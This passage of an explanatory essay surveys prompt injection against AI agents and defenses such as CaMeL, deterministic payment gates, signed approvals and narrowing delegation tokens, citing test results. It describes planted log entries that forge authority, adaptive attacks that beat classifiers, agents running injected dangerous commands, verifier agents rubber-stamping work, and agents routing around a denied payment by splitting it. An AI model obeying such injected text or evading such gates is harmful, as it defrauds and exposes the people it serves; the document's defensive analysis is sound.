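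In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier calls prompt injection unsolvable but also admits that nobody knows whether a model with a single input channel could ever be immune. The second claim is easier to defend, because the failure of today's defenses doesn't prove that none can work. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) treat prompt injection as the first step of a longer attack, so defenders can try to stop the attacker at a later step, such as before they gain more privileges or spread to other systems.

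### Why databases got a complete fix

Databases once had a similar problem, known as SQL injection. Many programs query databases in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written program may paste whatever a visitor types into the middle of an SQL command. A visitor asked for a supplier's name can then type a piece of SQL instead, and the database runs it.

The remedy is a parameterized query. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it, and separately sends the text for the gap. The database treats this text as a name whatever it contains, so the visitor cannot add a command.

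In his December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warned that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it may lead developers to expect an equally complete fix. A language model does not separate instructions from data, and he thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be properly fixed.

David C suggests comparing a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that has special privileges and can be tricked into using them for somebody who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable", so its developers can only make attacks rarer and less harmful. He advises that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

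Even the complete fix for SQL injection spread slowly. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, it peaked around 2010, and safer defaults made it rare on websites only after a decade of breaches.

### Four ways to mark instructions inside a model

By 2025, researchers had proposed several ways to separate instructions from data inside a model. The simplest is to reserve tokens for marking roles. Software converts text into numbered tokens, and if it is written properly, ordinary text cannot produce the numbers reserved for the markers.

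A model learns how to treat the markers through training on an instruction hierarchy. Developers rank the roles, usually with their own instructions above the user's and the user's above anything a tool returns. They train the model on examples in which instructions from different roles conflict, so that it learns to follow the higher-ranked one.

Structured queries combine the two methods and are modeled on the database remedy. Ordinary software puts the trusted instruction in one section and the outside text in another, and removes anything in the outside text that resembles a section marker. The developers then train the model to ignore commands in the outside text, using examples that contain such commands.

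Separate embeddings change the model's input more deeply. A model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it can calculate with. Normally the same word gets the same embedding wherever it came from. A designer can instead add a second list that depends on the source:

x = e(t) + s(c)

where e(t) is the ordinary embedding of the token t, c is its channel (instruction or data), and s(c) is a list of numbers that the model learns for that channel. Another version rotates the embeddings of data tokens by a fixed angle. In both versions, software sets the channel, so an outsider who chooses every word of a message still cannot choose c.

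Schneier and Raghavan object that a sender can copy delimiters. Reserved tokens and separate embeddings partly answer this objection, because the software controls these marks and a sender cannot copy them. But a sender may not need to copy them. Ye and colleagues found that imitating a user's style can have a similar effect.

With a parameterized query, the database never runs the visitor's text as a command. All four methods lack this guarantee, because the model still processes the data tokens together with the instructions, and training only makes it less likely to obey commands in the data. A perfectly reliable mark of origin is better evidence than a sender's claim, but the model can still give it too little weight.

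### Commands planted in error logs

Recent tests show how much models differ in this respect. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that read error logs to investigate faults in cloud computing systems and can run commands to repair them. Programs often copy the user input that caused an error into the log, so an ordinary user can put text there without special access.

One planted entry described a permission error and continued "Resolution per SOP-2847", followed by a command that would give an account broad new powers. The entry was a prompt injection, and it also forged authority by citing an invented procedure number to present the command as company policy.

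Shah tried 32 such attacks five times on each of eight models, whose instructions said they could run commands to investigate and fix issues. The table gives the results in percent. The last column comes from ten harmless logs, also tried five times each.

| Model | Ran the planted command word for word | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command after a harmless log |
|---|---|---|---|
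| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2 | 99.4 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 88.1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 62.5 | 2 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1 | 41.2 | 0 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6 | 57.5 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9 | 42.5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 0 |

The often-quoted range of 0 to 86.2 percent is correct, but it counts only commands copied exactly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied one, yet it ran other dangerous commands in 19.4 percent of attacks and in none of the harmless cases, so the planted text probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands of any kind slightly less often with an attack than without one, so its 8.8 percent rate of exact copies is better evidence that the attacks sometimes worked.

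Models could recognize an attack and still act badly. Sonnet detected the injection in 115 of 160 trials. Gemini removed a suspicious web address from one planted command and ran the rest. GPT-4o resisted an entry headed "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" all five times but obeyed the one citing SOP-2847 all five times. Devstral also obeyed this kind of entry, explaining, "The resolution is documented in the logs".

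Filters did little better. Microsoft's filter detected one of the 32 attacks and Google's detected none, although both caught the same commands when Shah removed the surrounding log format. Simply telling the agent not to carry out any fixes worked far better, reducing exact copying to 30.0 percent for Llama and to less than 2 percent for every other model, but it also stops the agent from making repairs.

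Shah intercepted the commands before they ran and used fixed patterns to decide which were dangerous, so the counts may contain errors. He also wrote the attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker could see which ones failed and rewrite them.

### Attacks that adapt to the defense

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built this kind of attacker in *AutoDojo*. A language model wrote a malicious text, received only a count of how many times it had worked, and used that count to write the next one. The model had six rounds for each target and had no information about which defense was in place. The researchers compared its results with those of a fixed, handwritten attack from an existing benchmark.

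The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, in percent, against four defenses for agents running on GPT-4o-mini:

| Defense | How it works | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | A classifier screens out text that resembles an injection | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| ProtectAI | A classifier does the same | 7.2 | 15.4 |
| DataFilter | A model removes instructions from incoming data | 12.6 | 33.4 |
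| DRIFT | Software restricts actions to those the request calls for, and a model looks for conflicting instructions | 2.6 | 6.4 |

PIGuard's perfect score against the fixed attack was almost useless for predicting its score against an adaptive attacker, just as Bell's low rate of accidental signals was a poor guide to deliberate ones.

A low attack success rate can also come from the model rather than the defense. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3 percent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense, so any product tested with that model would have looked highly effective.

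These are fairly small or old models, and newer ones resist standard attacks better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models and found that undefended GPT-5.5 never obeyed an attack, while GPT-4.1 obeyed 36.1 percent of the time. They caution against calling GPT-5.5 immune, because adaptive attackers in a large public competition had succeeded against every frontier model evaluated there.

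### A plan that outside text cannot change

If a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data, software around it can separate what each model receives. The programmer Simon Willison suggested using two models in 2023, and a group at Google and ETH Zurich developed the idea in 2025 into a system called CaMeL. Later papers, including *CaMeLoT* (2026), describe how it works:

1. A planning model receives the trusted user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but no outside text. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of the language Python.
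2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from an email or document, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an amount.
4. The interpreter stores the value with a tag that records where it came from and how the system may use it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against rules that the developer wrote.

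Suppose a clerk asks the manufacturer's payment agent to pay Norvik's invoice 2217 into the account on file. A simplified plan might look like this:

```
invoice = read_invoice("Norvik Castings", 2217)
amount  = ask_quarantined_model("What total is due?", invoice)
account = supplier_record("Norvik Castings").bank_account
pay(account, amount)
```

If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to send a second payment to a stranger, the planning model never receives it. The quarantined model receives it but cannot make payments, and the interpreter executes only the four lines above. This design closely resembles a telephone trunk on which no equipment detects tones.

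Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information fix the possible sequences of tool calls, and outside text cannot add another. Outside text can still affect which of the planned sequences runs. If the plan is to pay today when the supplier confirms delivery and to wait otherwise, a false confirmation triggers the payment.

Outside text can also change the values the plan uses. The quarantined model might return 480,000 euros instead of 48,000, and the payment would then be ten times too large. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an injection that makes the quarantined model quote private notes in a reply that the plan then sends. Every tool call follows the plan, but the notes leak. Tags help here because a rule can block the sending of any value that came from the notes.

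The tags can also be wrong. Peters-Gill and colleagues report another group's finding that CaMeL's interpreter can miss indirect influence. If outside text decides which branch of a plan runs, a value set in that branch may keep a trusted tag even though an outsider in effect chose it. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to track such influence.

### The cost in completed tasks

In Ma and colleagues' comparison of ten defenses, CaMeL was the most effective overall. On four of the five models, it also caused the largest drop in the number of tasks agents completed when not under attack.

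Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in which one agent divided the work among four others. Running every agent under CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A language model judged whether each task was complete. The drop might be larger or smaller for a single agent. The researchers switched off CaMeL's rules about tags, so the figures don't account for any legitimate actions those rules would have blocked.

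Most failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a plan before it had any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs another one can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for that. In some cases, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The plan continued with the wrong data because it had no step to check for this.

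Better planning can reduce these failures, which may explain why the strongest models lost less. But some requests leave the plan itself to the content. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks in their benchmarks into three kinds:

- The user states the action and all its details, as in "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street".
- The user states the action but leaves a detail to a document, as in a request to pay the bill in a certain file.
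- The user leaves the action itself to a document, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list at a certain web address.

A planning model has to read a to-do list to plan the tasks on it, but an agent that does so has to follow orders from a document, which is also what an attacker wants. With no defense, the fixed attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 43.3 percent of cases when the user stated everything, 63.9 percent when the user left a detail open and 87.5 percent when the user left the action open. With PIGuard, adapted attacks also succeeded more often when the action was open (54.2 percent) than when the task was fully stated (17.3 percent). An item that an attacker adds to a to-do list doesn't have to look like an injection, because every item on the list is an instruction.

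### Instructions that pass from one agent to another

The separation can also fail when one secure agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that all ran CaMeL. They asked the first agent to summarize some job applications and send the summary to Julie on the chat service Slack. It got the applications from a database agent and had a quarantined model summarize them. It then told a messaging agent to send the summary, and included the summary's text in the instruction.

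The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The first two agents never changed their plans, but the messaging agent treated everything it received from the first agent as a trusted request, so its planning model read the hidden instruction and added the email to its plan. Outlook failed in a similar way when it forwarded the forged State Department message.

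Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner can read, and values from outside sources, which the planner cannot read. The interpreter rejects any call whose instruction depends on a tool's output, and it keeps the tags on values as they move between agents.

In tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent ran it separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL's completion rate on the maintenance tasks was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of separate CaMeL agents. The attacks were not adapted to multi-CaMeL, so its design is a better reason than the test result to believe that it stops attacks.

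The design assumes a hierarchy in which each agent may take orders from the one above it. Norvik's agent is not above the manufacturer's, so its whole message belongs in the part for outside values. The manufacturer's own staff or rules have to determine what the payment agent may do with it.

### How far the telephone comparison goes

Bell's engineers could list every signal they needed to move to a separate channel, but nobody can list every possible instruction to a model, because almost any sentence can serve as one, including a supposed repair procedure in an error log. This is a serious problem for filters, which have to recognize instructions by their wording. It matters less for CaMeL, which separates text by where it came from and would keep the log entry from the planning model however innocent it looked.

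A bigger difference is that a telephone switch could carry speech without interpreting it or acting on it, so Bell lost nothing by disconnecting the tone receivers from the voice path. An agent paying an invoice has to act on the amount it reads there. CaMeL can keep the invoice from adding steps to the plan, but the amount still has to reach the payment tool. Schneier's fourth step is therefore too strong as a claim about whole systems, since designers can separate a great deal outside the model. It still holds for tasks in which the content has to determine the action.

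The economics also differ. Common Channel Interoffice Signaling reduced fraud, but it also made calls faster, allowed new services and saved money on equipment, and those benefits helped pay for it. CaMeL so far completes fewer tasks than an unprotected agent and makes extra calls to a second model, so a company that has never been attacked may see no benefit in using it.

A separate control channel may have some compensating benefits, though they are less obvious to a customer than a call that connects several seconds sooner. A plan written as a program can be checked before it runs, which is the purpose of *CaMeLoT*. A company can also protect its own agent without waiting for its suppliers, whereas Bell needed compatible equipment at both ends of a trunk.

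### When an agent needs only a few actions

One reply to Schneier is that most applications don't need a general solution, because their agents need only a few permitted actions. Schneier partly agrees. For a drive-through restaurant, he recommends a system that is trained narrowly on food orders and refers everything else to a manager. A customer might still get free fries from it, but could not get the money in the cash drawer.

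The telephone keypad, with its short list of requests, supports this reply. Shah similarly points out that an agent that can only read logs cannot change anyone's permissions, whatever the logs contain. David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do.

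Ma and colleagues report encouraging results for Progent, a defense that restricts an agent's tools according to the user's request. In their main tests, adapted attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 7.7 percent of the time with Progent and 52.4 percent without any defense. Progent reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points. It did worse on a second set of tasks involving programming, shopping and daily errands. There, even the fixed attack succeeded 19.3 percent of the time when the user had left the action open.

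It is unclear how many applications can manage with a short list. Ma and colleagues don't measure how often people leave details to the agent instead of spelling out every action, but they think it is typical. Companies may also want an agent because it can handle requests that nobody listed in advance.

A short list of permitted actions helps less when one of those actions is dangerous. If the manufacturer let its agent pay only accounts already on file, a message from Norvik's agent could not redirect the 48,000 euros. But someone has to update the file when a supplier really does change banks, and if the agent may do that, an attacker only has to get it to replace the account number.

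### A false claim on the trusted channel

Suppose the manufacturer had a perfect version of CaMeL, in which no outside text could affect the plan. A man who says he works for Ines Norvik calls the clerk and gives her a new account number. She believes him and types into the trusted channel: "Norvik's head of finance has approved a new account. Update the record and pay invoice 2217 there."

The planning model writes a correct plan, and the interpreter carries it out. An authorized employee gave the order over the channel reserved for orders, and no injection took place. The 48,000 euros still go to a thief because the employee made the same kind of mistake as Medidata's staff.

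Signaling System 7 had the same limitation, since other operators could still send false messages. Moving commands to a separate path determines who can give them, but the manufacturer still needs another way to find out whether Norvik approved the new account.

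## Checking authority outside the model before an action

A company can let a language model read suppliers' requests without letting it move money on its own. The model submits a payment request, and ordinary code, called a deterministic gate, applies fixed rules to determine whether to send it to the bank. Given the same payment request, records and time, the gate returns the same result, however persuasive the text the model has read.

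Suppose Norvik Castings really has changed banks, and the manufacturer's payment agent asks to send 48,000 euros to the new account. The gate looks for an approval, a small signed record, and compares it with the payment:

```
release the payment only if
    the signatures on the approval verify
    the signers include Norvik's head of finance
        and the manufacturer's finance manager
    approval.payee, .account, .amount = payment.payee, .account, .amount
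    approval.recipient = this manufacturer's payment gate
    approval.expires > now
    approval.serial_number is unused
```

If the quarantined model in a CaMeL system misreads the invoice as 480,000 euros, the amount won't match the approval and the gate will block the payment. The recipient and serial-number lines prevent anyone from presenting the approval to another customer, as in DKIM replay, or using it twice. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a similar monitor, which ties a permission to a recipient, an amount and a number of uses. The monitor reserves one use before the payment goes out, so two simultaneous requests can't share it.

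The gate also has to be the only way to reach the bank, a requirement that security engineers call complete mediation. An agent that holds the password for the company's online banking can bypass the gate.

A valid, unexpired approval may still be the wrong one. *ActWithin* (2026), which deals with batches of delegated payments, notes that automatic signature and quota checks do not show which business revision the payer has selected. If Norvik invoiced 48,000 euros and then reduced the invoice to 45,000 after a return, the gate might find valid approvals for both amounts. Somebody has to cancel the older approval, or the gate has to look up the current invoice.

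### Tests of identity labels and invalid approvals

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, tested models and a gate on simulated tasks in which a message could lead to a protected action, such as a payment. Their example is a message claiming that somebody has approved a $100 expense. They distinguished who can deliver a message, whose signatures authorize the action, and who can ask the tool to perform it. A system diagram can easily merge these roles, but an agent that relays an approval may have no right to sign one.

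Each task came in two versions with identical text, but the claim was true in one and false in the other. The model could request the action, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. Because no model could tell from the text which version it had, the experiment measured how much models rely on a claim, not how well they detect lies.

In one part, with 60 tasks and no gate, Zhu and colleagues varied the information that came with the claim. The table shows how often each model requested the action, in percent, first when the claim was false and then when it was true:

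| Information with the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 / 0.0 | 50.0 / 56.7 | 98.3 / 95.0 |
| Words asserting authority | 0.0 / 0.0 | 50.0 / 46.7 | 98.3 / 98.3 |
| Verified identity of the source | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 98.3 / 98.3 |
| Outdated or out-of-scope credentials | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 46.7 / 48.3 |
| Metadata unrelated to authority | 0.0 / 0.0 | 83.3 / 83.3 | 95.0 / 98.3 |

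A verified identity made Nemotron stop acting on both false and true claims. Irrelevant metadata made it act more often, so its response to the identity label may have had little to do with identity. Claude never acted and Llama nearly always did, which left little room for a label to change their behavior.

An earlier experiment with 24 tasks found the opposite effect. When the claim came with an authenticated delegation of authority, Claude's requests on false claims rose by 33 to 42 percentage points and Nemotron's by 33 to 38, with similar rises on true claims. The experiment changed identity and authority together, so it can't show which of them the models responded to. A developer who writes "verified sender" into the context window therefore can't reliably predict how a given model will respond.

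In a separate experiment, four models each received 240 cases with a false claim and an invalid proof of authorization. Nemotron requested the protected action in 52.1 percent of cases, Llama in 54.2 percent, GPT-5.4 in 0.8 percent and Claude in none. The gate carried out none of these requests.

Zhu and colleagues built the gate to reject every invalid proof, so that last zero reflects the design and isn't a statistical finding. The gate could fail only through a bug or a way around it. The request rates show why a company would still want the gate, because with two of the four models it was the only thing preventing hundreds of unauthorized actions.

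Models are also poorly suited to make the gate's checks. Zhu and colleagues tried ten kinds of altered proof, and only replaying an outdated one greatly reduced requests in at least three models. A model can read an old date but can't tell from the text that a signature is invalid.

### A false claim with a valid proof

The gate's rule for a proof π was

Verify(π) = Bind(π) and Fresh(π) and (some qualified group Q is contained in S(π))

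where Bind checks that the signatures cover this claim, action, object and scope, Fresh checks the time limits, and S(π) is the set of people or systems that signed. Several signatures from one signer count once. Nothing in the rule tests whether the claim is true.

Zhu and colleagues define the "authority cut" as the size of the smallest qualified group. It is one if a single signature is enough and two if the policy requires any two of three signers. An attacker who controls fewer signers than the authority cut cannot construct a valid proof of a false claim.

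In a test with Llama on 80 tasks, no false claim led to the action when too few signers were compromised, but every false claim did when enough were, because the proofs were then valid. Lingo's signatures on the New Hampshire calls were likewise valid signatures on false claims. The test confirms little beyond the mechanism, because the entry tests partly required models to behave as expected, and Claude and Nemotron failed them.

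The bound depends mainly on the signers. It assumes that each controls a separate key and that an honest signer never signs an unsupported claim. If somebody tricked Ines Norvik into approving the wrong account, she would break the second assumption even though nobody had stolen a key.

Requiring more signatures can also stop legitimate work. In another experiment, when the policy required two of three signers, Claude requested the action in only 0.8 percent of the cases where the claim was true.

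### Real attackers and a list of permitted payees

In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) tested a gate that checked each of a payment agent's transfers against a fixed policy. The attacks came from a public contest that offered prizes of up to $5,000 for making the agent send funds to a forbidden recipient. Uchibeke replayed the 4,371 attacks on 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with and without the gate. A simple classifier labeled 1,609 of the attacks as claims of authority, the largest category.

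At the three levels with a list of permitted recipients, forbidden transfers occurred in 140 of 76,842 runs (0.18 percent) without the gate and in none of 69,297 runs with it. With the gate, 25,370 payments still went through, so it wasn't blocking everything.

The attacks came from only 790 sessions at these levels, and two sessions produced half of the forbidden transfers. Uchibeke therefore bases a cautious upper limit on the number of sessions. With no failures in 790, the true rate is probably below 3/790, or 0.38 percent. His company makes the specification behind the gate, but counting executed transfers leaves little room for judging the results favorably, because no model had to decide whether an attack had succeeded.

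These results depend on a correct list. They don't help the manufacturer decide whether to add Norvik's new account to it.

### Rules written from a summary

A more flexible gate can derive its list from the user's request, as Progent does. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that this can fail in long conversations. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the software compacts it by having a model write a summary that replaces the earlier messages. In all 1,108 automatic compactions Fei and colleagues recorded in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, the software inserted this summary as a message from the user.

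In one test, the user had named a payee and later asked the agent to pay the rent. An attacker's notice listed a different account but contained no instructions to the model. When Progent derived its rules from the user's own words, it never permitted the attacker's account. When it derived them from the summary, it permitted that account in 91 percent of cases with one rule generator and 59 percent with another. The gate enforced these rules correctly, but the rules were wrong because they treated the summarizer quoting the user, written "summarizer | user" in Lampson and colleagues' notation, as the user.

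Fei and colleagues also prove a limit on any system that has only the text to go by. Let p(real) be the probability that it permits an account from a genuine notice and p(forged) the probability that it permits one from a forgery. Then

p(real) − p(forged) ≤ TV

where TV is the total variation distance, which measures how distinguishable the two kinds of text are on a scale from 0 to 1. If the distance is 0.1 and the system accepts 95 percent of genuine notices, it must accept at least 85 percent of forgeries. If an attacker can copy Norvik's notices exactly, the distance is zero and the two rates are equal. A better model or a more careful summary can't change this.

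The proposed remedy attaches a checksum to each user message when it arrives and gives the rule generator only those messages, complete and in order. In 40 attacked tasks, no attacker's action went through. The remedy relies on the software to identify the user correctly, and it treats anything the user pastes into a message as the user's own words.

### Delegation that can only narrow

A payment agent may hand part of its work to another agent, along with permission to do it. Suppose the manufacturer's finance manager allows the payment agent to pay approved invoices up to 50,000 euros until Friday. The payment agent could then allow a second agent to pay invoice 2217 to the account on file, today only. The second agent should not be able to extend this permission to other invoices.

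In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a broker, a program between the agents and their tools, to enforce this. The broker issues each agent a token, a signed list of what the agent may do. To delegate, an agent asks the broker for a new token, and the broker can add restrictions but not remove any. If A₀ is the set of actions that the person allowed and A₁, A₂ and so on are the sets passed along the chain, then

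A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ …

Each token works only for the program it names, and the broker checks the token before every tool call. In this design only the broker has the checksum key, whereas in Donno and colleagues' prototype an intermediary that held the key could rewrite its own authority.

Dantuluri and Sundi argue from the design that authority can't grow, but they give no formal proof. They tested the broker with 200,000 random or altered tokens, and it accepted none. Any working checksum should produce this result, because guessing a valid one at random is practically impossible. The test therefore mainly rules out careless programming errors.

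Their more useful measurement is of what an attacker gains by taking over a sub-agent. In 2,000 simulated cases, a sub-agent with an ordinary all-purpose credential could perform all 8,100 available actions, while one with a narrowed token could perform 1.5 on average. The researchers acknowledge that the ratio depends on how large they made the environment. More importantly, the smaller figure depends on the task and would stay the same if the company connected more tools.

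The design depends on knowing which program is presenting a token. When the researchers let an attacker present the victim's program identity, a stolen token worked. They didn't run a live model in these tests, and they sell a related commercial product. The token also can't prevent a mistake within its limits, so an agent permitted to pay Norvik can still pay it for goods that never arrived.

### Claims with log records attached

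A narrowed token limits what Norvik's agent may request, but the manufacturer may also want evidence for a statement such as "Ines approved this account". *PCM* describes a protocol for attaching it:

1. The agent's tool calls go through a signer, a separate service that the agent cannot control. The signer records each call, and each approval by a person, in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.
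2. To support a claim, the agent attaches the relevant records and a short proof that they are in the log. The signer signs the whole message.
3. The recipient checks the message against signing keys it already trusts and labels each claim proven, unproven or failed.

The log is a Merkle tree, which repeatedly combines hashes (short digital fingerprints) of records in pairs until one hash remains. Proving that a record is in a log of n records therefore takes only about log₂ n hashes, or about 20 for a million records. A claim is still unproven if the only evidence for it is the agent's own report.

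In an early version of the protocol, an agent could forge authority by citing a genuine approval for a different request. A person had approved a $5 refund, and an agent cited that approval in a request for $50. The software marked the approval as proven and left the recipient to compare the two amounts. The revised protocol's "covers" check requires the approval either to match the request's action and details or to have created the permission that the agent is using.

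The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the agent cannot fabricate a record or widen a delegated permission. It also reports a test with 926 messages, of which 712 contained lies. A recipient using plain A2A accepted all 712 lies. A recipient using the protocol accepted ten, all based on old evidence. In five of those ten, the agent cited a pass from software tests that had since failed after a change to the code.

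Two of the four hypotheses the author wrote down beforehand failed. He had predicted that the recipient would accept no lies, but it accepted ten. He had also predicted that at least 99 percent of honest claims would count as proven, but only 97.4 percent did. The count of ten may make the protocol look slightly better than it is, because he had fixed several flaws after an earlier run and then retested it on mostly the same messages.

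This check depends mostly on the signer being honest. Whoever controls the signer's key can invent approvals, and a thief who can log in as Ines where she approves requests can create a genuine record of an approval she never gave. The manufacturer also has to obtain Norvik's signing key in advance and know which of Norvik's staff may change bank details.

### Call-back through the gate

Calling the supplier back gives the gate evidence from outside the message. Fei and colleagues' proof suggests the gate needs such evidence when forged and genuine notices look alike. The code should take Norvik's telephone number from the supplier record as it stood before the request. If the model supplies the number, it may copy one from the message, just as Apache's employee took one from the letterhead. Changes to the number on record should also have to pass the gate.

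*Provable Authority* (2026) describes a similar division of labor. Its example agent may pay an established vendor's routine $3,800 invoice on its own. Before the agent can pay $50,000 to a new vendor, the system requires verified evidence of the payee and destination, a named manager's approval of that exact transaction, and a second approver. The example illustrates a design and doesn't measure how often it would stop fraud.

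Zhu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that agents can use the answer to a call-back. After the gate blocked 257 requests, the researchers gave the models a current copy of the true record, and the models chose a safe next step in all 257 cases. The models didn't have to find a trustworthy source themselves. None of these experiments had an agent telephone a supplier, so the direct evidence for call-back still comes from frauds against people.

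### Two approvers from the same model

A company might let a second model approve payments to save its staff time. If each approver misses a share p of forgeries and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss the same one is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each misses one forgery in five, a correlation of 0.5 raises the share that both miss from 4 percent to 12.

Language models tend to make errors on the same cases. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports this pattern in votes from 28 models on four tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlation between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also between more accurate models. If a company buys two excellent models, their errors may therefore be less independent than it expects.

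Using different models as the two approvers can still help. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the errors that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made when checking other agents' work. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1 percent on research tasks and 20.6 percent on programming tasks. These were ordinary mistakes, though, and an attacker who writes one forgery to convince both approvers may cause more overlap.

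Giving both approvers the same text weakens the control even if the models differ. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) treats a shared prompt or shared retrieved documents as a possible cause of identical failures, unless tests show otherwise. Some verifier agents in *TeamBench* (2026) didn't examine the evidence and just repeated the other agent's statement that it had finished the work. The verifiers' false-acceptance rate was 49.4 percent when they gave a verdict, or 22.3 percent with the 942 missing verdicts included in the count.

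A gate that counts signatures can't detect when the same false message has persuaded every signer. Two copies of a model with separate keys count as two signers, so the authority cut is two, but one false email may persuade both to sign, as happened with Medidata's approvers.

### Waiting without losing the approval

A waiting period has to come before the gate releases the money. *TrustBound* (2026) gives the example of a travel company that pauses its hotel-booking agent after a $200 payment request gets no reply. The pause stops new requests, but the earlier payment may still be queued at the payment provider and go through minutes later.

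A waiting period can also outlast a person's grant of authority. Under the protocol in *PCM*, a grant lasts at most 24 hours, so one made at the start of a three-day wait would expire before the payment. The gate could collect the final approval at the end of the wait, which would also leave less time for Ines's answer to go out of date.

Checking authority outside the model slows an agent down, though the delay is hard to quantify. The checks themselves take about 2.6 millionths of a second for Dantuluri and Sundi's broker and about a thousandth for *PCM*, so nearly all the delay comes from waiting for people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that developers largely measure agents by speed, accuracy and throughput, which gives them a reason to shorten any wait. If an invoice is due in a week and the request arrives on time, a three-day wait does the manufacturer no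 harm, but an agent booking the last seat on a flight can't wait that long.

### Approval as a habit

A person asked to review every payment may soon approve them all. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imagined systems, one that refers five actions a day to a reviewer and one that refers 500. The second nominally has more oversight, but its tired reviewer is more likely to approve a malicious action. Anthropic and Perplexity described this "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

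Reports of actual damage support the concern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. Such reports leave out approvals that prevented damage, so they can't be used to calculate how often user review fails.

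*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. Software that treats 50 past approvals as a sign of trust and stops asking could therefore be relying on approvals that people gave without paying attention. However, the Singapore document also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt their agents more often, even though they also approve actions automatically more often.

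The manufacturer can reduce the number of approval requests by letting the gate release ordinary payments to accounts on file and requiring a person's approval only for new accounts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. The prompt "Pay Norvik Castings 48,000 euros?" looks normal even if the account changed yesterday, so it also needs to show the approver that change, who asked for it, and whether anybody has called Norvik.

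### Where agents and clerks differ

Software applies a rule more consistently than people do. Medidata's second transfer failed because an approver who had approved the first happened to notice a strange address. A gate makes the same comparison on every payment, even when a message seems to come from the president. It applies a mistaken rule just as consistently, as when Progent enforced a policy drawn from the attacker's notice.

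The same deception can also work on many agents. A thief who fools one company's clerk has to start again with the next, who may be more suspicious, but he can send the same text to every company that uses the same model with similar instructions. When Uchibeke replayed whole conversations, one group of 103 attempts with forged receipts produced 111 of the 113 forbidden transfers at one level.

The attacks transferred much less well between different models. Only 73 of 2,809 attacks defeated any model, and only one defeated five. Uchibeke ran each combination once, so these figures don't show how reliably an attack would work on other copies of the same model.

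Agents may also lack knowledge that a colleague picks up without trying. A purchasing manager might know that Ines is on leave, or that Norvik has used the same bank for 30 years. The payment agent knows this only if it is in a record that the agent reads. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash recognized an impostor in one channel and accepted him in another, where it couldn't see the earlier conversation. But background knowledge can also help a thief, as news of a possible acquisition did at Medidata.

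A clerk whose manager refuses a payment will usually stop or ask why. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for alternatives when they are denied permission. That persistence is useful when a file is missing, but if the gate blocks a payment of 48,000 euros, a payment agent might split it into ten smaller ones or ask another agent to send the money. The gate therefore has to add up related payments and apply the same limits to every agent that can reach the bank.
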